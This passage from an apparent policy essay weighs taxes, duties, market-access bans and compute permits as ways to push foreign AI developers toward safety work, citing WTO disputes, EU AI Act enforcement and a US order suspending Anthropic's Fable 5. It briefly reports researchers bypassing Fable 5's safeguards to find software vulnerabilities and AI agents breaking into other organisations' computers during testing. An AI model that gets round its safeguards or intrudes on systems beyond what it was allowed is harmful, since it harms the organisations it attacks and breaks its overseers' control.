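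Even for goods, it is still uncertain whether a government may impose a charge to offset weak foreign rules. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that on 25 September the WTO agreed, at Russia's request, to set up a panel on the EU's carbon border charge. India, China, the United States and fifteen other members reserved the right to take part. The EU says its charge follows WTO rules.

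A WTO ruling may have little practical effect. The Appellate Body has been unable to work since 2019 because members have not agreed on new judges. A country that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 such appeals, although many countries have chosen not to file them.

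### Taxing use instead of imports

A tax on all use of AI would avoid the need to determine where a service comes from. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax". Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and many developers charge for their services by the token. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10 percent, the developer pays 10 cents to the government where the customer uses the model, even if the model runs elsewhere.

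Developers could cheat by misreporting how many tokens they used, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company checks the reported number of tokens from outside, without examining the model's inner workings.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard rate based on average use.
3. If that fails too, it carries out a fuller audit with access to the model's inner workings.

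Having cloud companies report AI use is more practical than a customs inspection, because they already collect information about the computing they sell. But some developers run models on their own servers. Irwin and colleagues would place the same obligations on a company that is both developer and cloud provider, which would then be checking itself. A cloud company abroad might also refuse to report to a foreign tax office.

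Tokens are also an awkward unit, because models divide text differently and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest separate rates for different families of models.

The proposed tax would collect nothing from the insurer in Munich because it applies only to final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exclude services sold between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. They also list models that customers run themselves as a problem for further research. A percentage tax, like a percentage duty, would raise nothing on free output.

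The proposal is also meant to protect government revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers, not to improve safety. An answer from a carefully tested model can have as many tokens as one from an untested model, so both would be taxed the same amount. To reward safety, a government would have to extend the tax to business customers and refund it to developers that prove they have complied. Offering the refund to domestic and foreign developers on the same terms would reduce the legal risk, but a tax that in practice fell almost entirely on foreign companies could still count as unequal treatment.

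The rate of such a tax would still have to be well above the cost gap, but countries could lower it by acting together. Based on Anthropic's finances in the first nine months of 2026, a country with 30 percent of the company's sales would need a rate about 3.5 times the gap, while a group of countries with 80 percent of sales would need a rate only 1.3 times the gap.

Faivre and Cen consider a wider range of taxes and recommend matching each to a particular harm. Most of their options would do little about foreign rivals. A tax on data centres' electricity, which Virginia lawmakers have approved, is easy to measure because utilities already record usage. But it falls on computing inside the country, and Faivre and Cen warn that energy taxes may lead companies to move computing abroad. A tax on corporate profits is easy to avoid by recording profits in a low-tax country, and it collects little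 from developers that lose money.

Faivre and Cen also suggest using AI taxes to pay for government oversight. This is more promising for safety, because the tax does not have to change any developer's behaviour. If customers in a country bought $20 billion of AI services a year, a 0.1 percent tax would raise $20 million. At Brundage and colleagues' starting price, that would pay for about 20 audits at the second level. The government would still need a law giving its auditors access to the models.

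Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have practical advantages over new safety agencies. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills can need sixty votes. But they describe taxation as a complement to other AI rules.

### American threats over foreign digital rules

The existing measure closest to a tax on foreign AI is the digital services tax, which several European countries charge on large technology companies' revenue. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* describes a proposal for an EU-wide version. The tax would cover companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. All member states would have to agree, and Ireland, Sweden and others are reluctant. The US State Department has rejected the proposal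 as unfair to American companies.

An AI tax with the same thresholds would miss many of the developers that worry safety advocates, including small ones such as MiniMax. Most of the companies that owed the tax would be American.

By late June 2026, President Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The dispute spread from taxes to regulation in July, when members of Congress asked for an investigation of the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce.

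Days later, after the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump said that the United States would open such an investigation and that he was considering a tariff. *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026) presents this as an order. But he had probably not formally initiated the investigation by 28 November, when a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to do so.

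The United States has used Section 301 against weak foreign rules on goods. In 2026 it imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent after investigating whether its trading partners banned imports made with forced labour. In November it proposed tariffs of up to 35 percent over excess manufacturing capacity. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) notes that weak protection of workers' rights contributed to the findings.

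The proposed Section 301 tariffs are the closest American precedent for using a tariff to respond to lax regulation, but officials did not set the rates by calculating how much producers saved from it. Many of the proposed rates reflect existing trade deals, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). The tariffs were not yet in force at the start of December.

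### When the largest developers are American

If the EU charged a safety duty on AI services, American companies would be the most affected. The EU could exempt those that had complied with its rules, but that might not prevent a dispute. The Digital Markets Act also sets the same conditions for companies from every country, and the fine on Google still led to a tariff threat.

The United States could retaliate with tariffs that cost far more than the duty. Suppose the EU bought $20 billion of American AI services a year and half of the sales came from developers that had not complied. A 1 percent duty on those sales would raise $100 million. The United States imported about $600 billion of goods from the EU in 2024, so raising its tariffs on those goods by one percentage point would cost about $6 billion, sixty times as much. American buyers would probably pay most of that at first, but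 European exporters would lose sales.

Such threats have sometimes worked. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. France, Italy and Austria introduced their taxes despite similar threats, but those taxes raise money whether or not they change anyone's conduct. A government would have less reason to risk a trade war over a safety duty that collected very little and did not change what developers do.

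The United States would face less risk of retaliation if it charged Chinese developers, since China has approved no American models that it could exclude in return. But the duty would collect little from developers with small American sales or free models. Its basis would also be odd, because the American safety laws whose costs it would offset come from California, New York and Illinois, while only the federal government can charge tariffs.

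## Making market access depend on safety requirements

A developer that faces a duty can pay it and go on selling an untested model. A market-access condition removes that option because a company can sell in the market only if it meets stated requirements. It also spares officials the hardest part of setting a cost-offsetting tariff, which is estimating how much developers save by not meeting those requirements. Officials still have to decide what to require and check whether each developer has complied.

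### What exclusion costs a developer

Under a duty, a developer weighs the cost of compliance against a slice of its sales in the importing country. Under a threat of exclusion, it weighs that cost against all the profit it makes there. K is again the compliance cost, R the developer's worldwide revenue and m the share of it earned in the importing country. If g is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, complying is cheaper when:

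K < g × mR

The compliance cost K cancelled out of the tariff formula because a cheaper rule also produced a lower duty. When market access depends on compliance, a cheaper rule leaves the right-hand side of the condition unchanged, so the condition is easier to meet when K is small.

Anthropic's 2025 finances can again represent those of a foreign rival, this time one that would lose 30 percent of its revenue if shut out of the market. Epoch AI estimated revenue of $4.5 billion, costs of $9.7 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, so losing the market would cost the rival $540 million a year in gross profit. The last column uses the revenue and costs from Anthropic's share prospectus with the same margin.

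| | Epoch AI's estimates | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit lost through exclusion | $540 million | $551 million |
| Compliance cost at 0.1% of total costs | $10 million | $13 million |
| Compliance cost at 5% of total costs | $485 million | $633 million |
| Highest compliance share at which complying still pays | 5.6% | 4.4% |

At 0.1 percent, exclusion costs more than forty times as much as compliance. At 5 percent, the developer would comply and come out $55 million ahead on Epoch AI's figures, but would leave the market on the prospectus's figures. Without the $1.5 billion legal settlement in the prospectus, compliance and exclusion cost almost the same.

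The result is sensitive to the margin. Tom's Hardware estimated a margin of 12 cents per dollar of sales for the first half of 2025. At that margin, exclusion from the market would have cost the developer about $165 million over the year, and it would have refused any requirement costing more than 1.3 percent of its budget. A year later the margin was 85 cents, and 30 percent of the developer's sales contributed about $4.2 billion in six months, roughly a quarter of its spending.

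Exclusion also puts pressure on developers that a tariff would barely affect. Assuming a 40 percent margin, losing 30 percent of its sales would have cost MiniMax $6.4 million over nine months. That is about twice what MiniMax would have spent on compliance if compliance took 1 percent of its costs. For Z.ai, the two amounts would have been roughly equal.

These calculations assume that the developer loses every sale in the country. If the condition covers one new model and the developer can keep selling its older ones, it loses only what the new model would have added. For a company with $65 billion in revenue and a model that raises revenue by 5 percent, 30 percent of the gain is $975 million a year. That is still far more than an audit costs, but much less than the whole market is worth. A developer with more demand than its computing power can serve would lose even less, since it could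 sell the same capacity elsewhere.

### Certifying countries and banning imports from the rest

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international system that makes market access depend on safety standards. A new body, the International AI Organization, would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

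The body would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. In one version of the standards, a country would have to license three things:

1. Each model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of California's present threshold.
2. Each company that trains models above a certain scale.
3. Each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

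Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries, partly to protect secrets. An international inspector who examined the best models might learn how to build them and pass that knowledge to a rival state. If national regulators inspect the models instead, most of the sensitive information stays in the country. A country without the staff to do this could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

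Members of international agreements often hope that another member will bear the cost of punishing a violator. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export bans a requirement for certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. They acknowledge that this would make the agreement harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could weaken it quickly.

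A ban on a whole country, like a country-wide tariff, penalizes its careful developers along with its careless ones. But losing market access usually costs developers more than complying would, so a ban, unlike a duty equal to the difference in regulatory costs, gives them a financial reason to ask their government for a safety law.

The phrase "goods whose supply chains embody AI" is broad enough that it could include the Munich insurer's claims software or a car whose engineers used a chatbot. Neither product would look any different if the model came from an uncertified country. Timber has a similar problem, which the Forest Stewardship Council addresses by certifying every company that handles the wood on its way to the customer. Trager and colleagues expect software to be harder to control than physical goods. A workable ban would probably have to start with direct sales of models.

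### What aviation, shipping and banking suggest

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but leaves it to national regulators to ground planes. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies.

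Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits its members, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that don't meet its standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that these systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and training must account for much of that decline. Trager and colleagues also cite a study of international treaties, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

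The record on money laundering is more ambiguous. Compliance with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether laundering fell. A country can pass every recommended law and still let criminals use its banks, so the Task Force separately assesses whether the laws achieve 11 stated outcomes. An AI certificate would need a similar second test, but regulators agree less on what a good outcome would be.

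An airport can refuse to let a plane land, but an AI developer with few foreign sales can ignore an import ban, which is why the proposal includes chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and would let only countries with certified rules import the most advanced chips. A few governments could enforce this restriction because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. It would threaten a developer's ability to train its next model, even if the developer sells little abroad. But it would not disable chips already delivered, and a country that learned to make its own could ignore it.

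### The EU's powers and their first use

The EU already sets conditions on market access for frontier models, although developers do not need approval before they start selling. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

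The fine avoids the tariff's main weakness because it depends on worldwide turnover. For a developer with 30 percent of its sales in the EU, a 3 percent fine equals a 10 percent duty on a year's EU sales. A 3 percent fine on Anthropic in 2025 would have been about $138 million, or eleven times a compliance cost of $13 million. But a developer also considers its chance of being caught. If that chance were one in ten each year, the expected fine would be about $14 million, barely more than the cost of complying.

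Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he says that an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a fine. This could have been true for Anthropic in 2025, when a full year's exclusion would have cost four times the maximum fine. A three-month exclusion would have cost about the same as the fine.

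The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

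The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests therefore obliged the companies to answer questions about their safety work, but they do not show that either company did more of it. No fine or order to withdraw a model had become public by early December.

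Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, and a rule that applies when a model is sold does less to constrain what a developer does inside its own laboratory. A developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research might never have to comply.

### Developers that complied, waited or stayed away

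Earlier disputes in Europe concerned privacy more than safety, but they show how AI companies have responded to regulators' demands. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Google opened its chatbot Bard in some 180 countries in May 2023 but held it back from the EU until July, while it answered questions from the Irish regulator.

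In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU a Llama model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It kept offering its text-only models there, so it did not leave the market entirely. Since Meta gave its Llama models away, it also had little direct revenue to lose.

Italy is a small market for OpenAI, but the requested changes were cheap, and the company could expect other European regulators to ask for them too. Meta's case is closer to the example in which compliance costs more than the sales are worth. No regulator in the three cases required tests for dangerous abilities, so the cases are better evidence that companies respond to exclusion than that exclusion improves safety.

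### The American order on Anthropic's models

In the clearest recent case, a government restricted its own country's exports. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

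On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own staff. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order came in a private letter from the Commerce Department, which required Anthropic to get permission before giving them access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

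The government lifted the order 18 days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in that time the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, assign staff to work with government testers and set aside computing power for government research. A threat to sales therefore led to new safety spending much faster than a tariff investigation could have.

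It is less clear how much that spending improved safety. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If Anthropic is right about the risk, the filter made the model less useful in order to block something people could get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, although it says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

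Anthropic faced other pressures to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off its models at will.

The US order to suspend access to Fable 5 was meant to keep a capability from hostile users, not to equalise costs between competitors, and it came without a published standard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the same test to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

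OpenAI had a similar complaint. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that, at the White House's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both companies pressed for a formal review process to replace case-by-case decisions. A developer can budget for a requirement it knows in advance, but if it cannot tell what officials will ask for, it may spend the money on lobbying them instead.

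### Permits for computing power

A market-access condition rewards a developer for reaching the required standard but not for exceeding it. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a system that would keep rewarding improvement. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits for it. The number of permits each developer needed would depend on a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations of its safeguards.

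As an invented example, suppose that permits for a large training run cost $50 million at a multiplier of 1. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $40 million, and one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $75 million. The second developer would save money by improving its safeguards enough to earn the 0.8 multiplier, as long as the improvements cost less than $35 million. This incentive depends on the size of the training run, not on sales in one country, so it would also apply to a developer that sells little or gives its models away.

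Christoph prefers to regulate computing power because cloud companies already measure it, whereas judging a model's abilities is subjective. The multiplier requires that judgement anyway. It also creates a timing problem because a developer needs permits before training, but evaluators cannot fully test a model until afterwards. The regulator could rely on the developer's record with earlier models, or calculate what the developer owes once the new model is finished.

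Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a training run to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring. The proposal is modeled on the EU's carbon market, where the EU issued too many permits at first and their price collapsed. A national permit system would also not cover models trained abroad, so countries that adopted one would still need an import condition or a limit on chip exports.

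### Checking the work

Regulators can check that a developer did safety work, but to judge its quality they need access to the model and expert evaluators. The AI Office has opened a channel for engineers and contractors to report violations anonymously, which may reveal more than a company's paperwork. Developers abroad could be harder to check if their governments discouraged staff from talking or kept inspectors out.

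The effect of a market access condition also depends on which company has to meet it. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published by Fast Company Middle East, summarises a mathematical model of a developer and a second company that builds a product on the developer's AI. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the second company alone, the developer may cut its own safety work by more than the second company adds, leaving the product less safe than it would have been with no rule.

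An import ban could have this effect if it made software sellers responsible for the models inside their products. Requirements on both companies worked better in some versions of the model, because each company could count on the other to contribute. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement for the AI provider never reduced total safety, which also supports placing the main duty on the developer.

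### Small markets, waiting and lost access

A country with few customers gains little leverage by threatening to deny market access. The next table shows the share of Anthropic's worldwide revenue that a country would have to account for before losing access to its market cost the company more than complying with its safety requirements. The table uses a gross margin of 40 percent for 2025 and 85 percent for 2026.

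| Compliance cost as a share of total costs | Market share needed, 2025 | Market share needed, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 34% | 6% |

Even a fairly small country could succeed alone if the requirement were cheap to meet, but an expensive one would take partners or a developer with high margins. The country could also accept the evidence a developer has already prepared for the EU. The developer would then spend almost nothing extra to enter, but the country would get no more safety work than the EU had required.

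A developer that has to delay a model in one market can still release it elsewhere, which reduces the revenue it loses. In the earlier example, a four-week delay to one model cost a $65 billion company $250 million in revenue worldwide. If the delay applied only in a market with 30 percent of its sales, the loss would be $75 million. The smaller loss makes the condition easier to accept, but people elsewhere would be using the model before the tests were finished. The wait would also use up much of the model's short lead over its rivals, so the developer might skip that market until its next release.

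Excluding a model also harms its customers. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software faced interruptions in June even if all their staff were American, and companies defending their networks lost a tool for finding flaws. A duty would have left the model on sale at a higher price. A government whose hospitals and banks depend on a foreign model may hesitate to remove it, and a developer that expects this hesitation has less reason to comply. Exclusion can also provoke the same trade retaliation as a duty, although treaty exceptions for protecting life fit exclusion better than they fit a duty.

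Some customers would switch to models that no market-access condition can control. A few weeks after the American order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published the full model for anyone to download. If the EU barred the Munich insurer's supplier for skipping safety tests, the insurer could run a model like Kimi K3 on its own computers, and that model's developer would have no European sales to lose.
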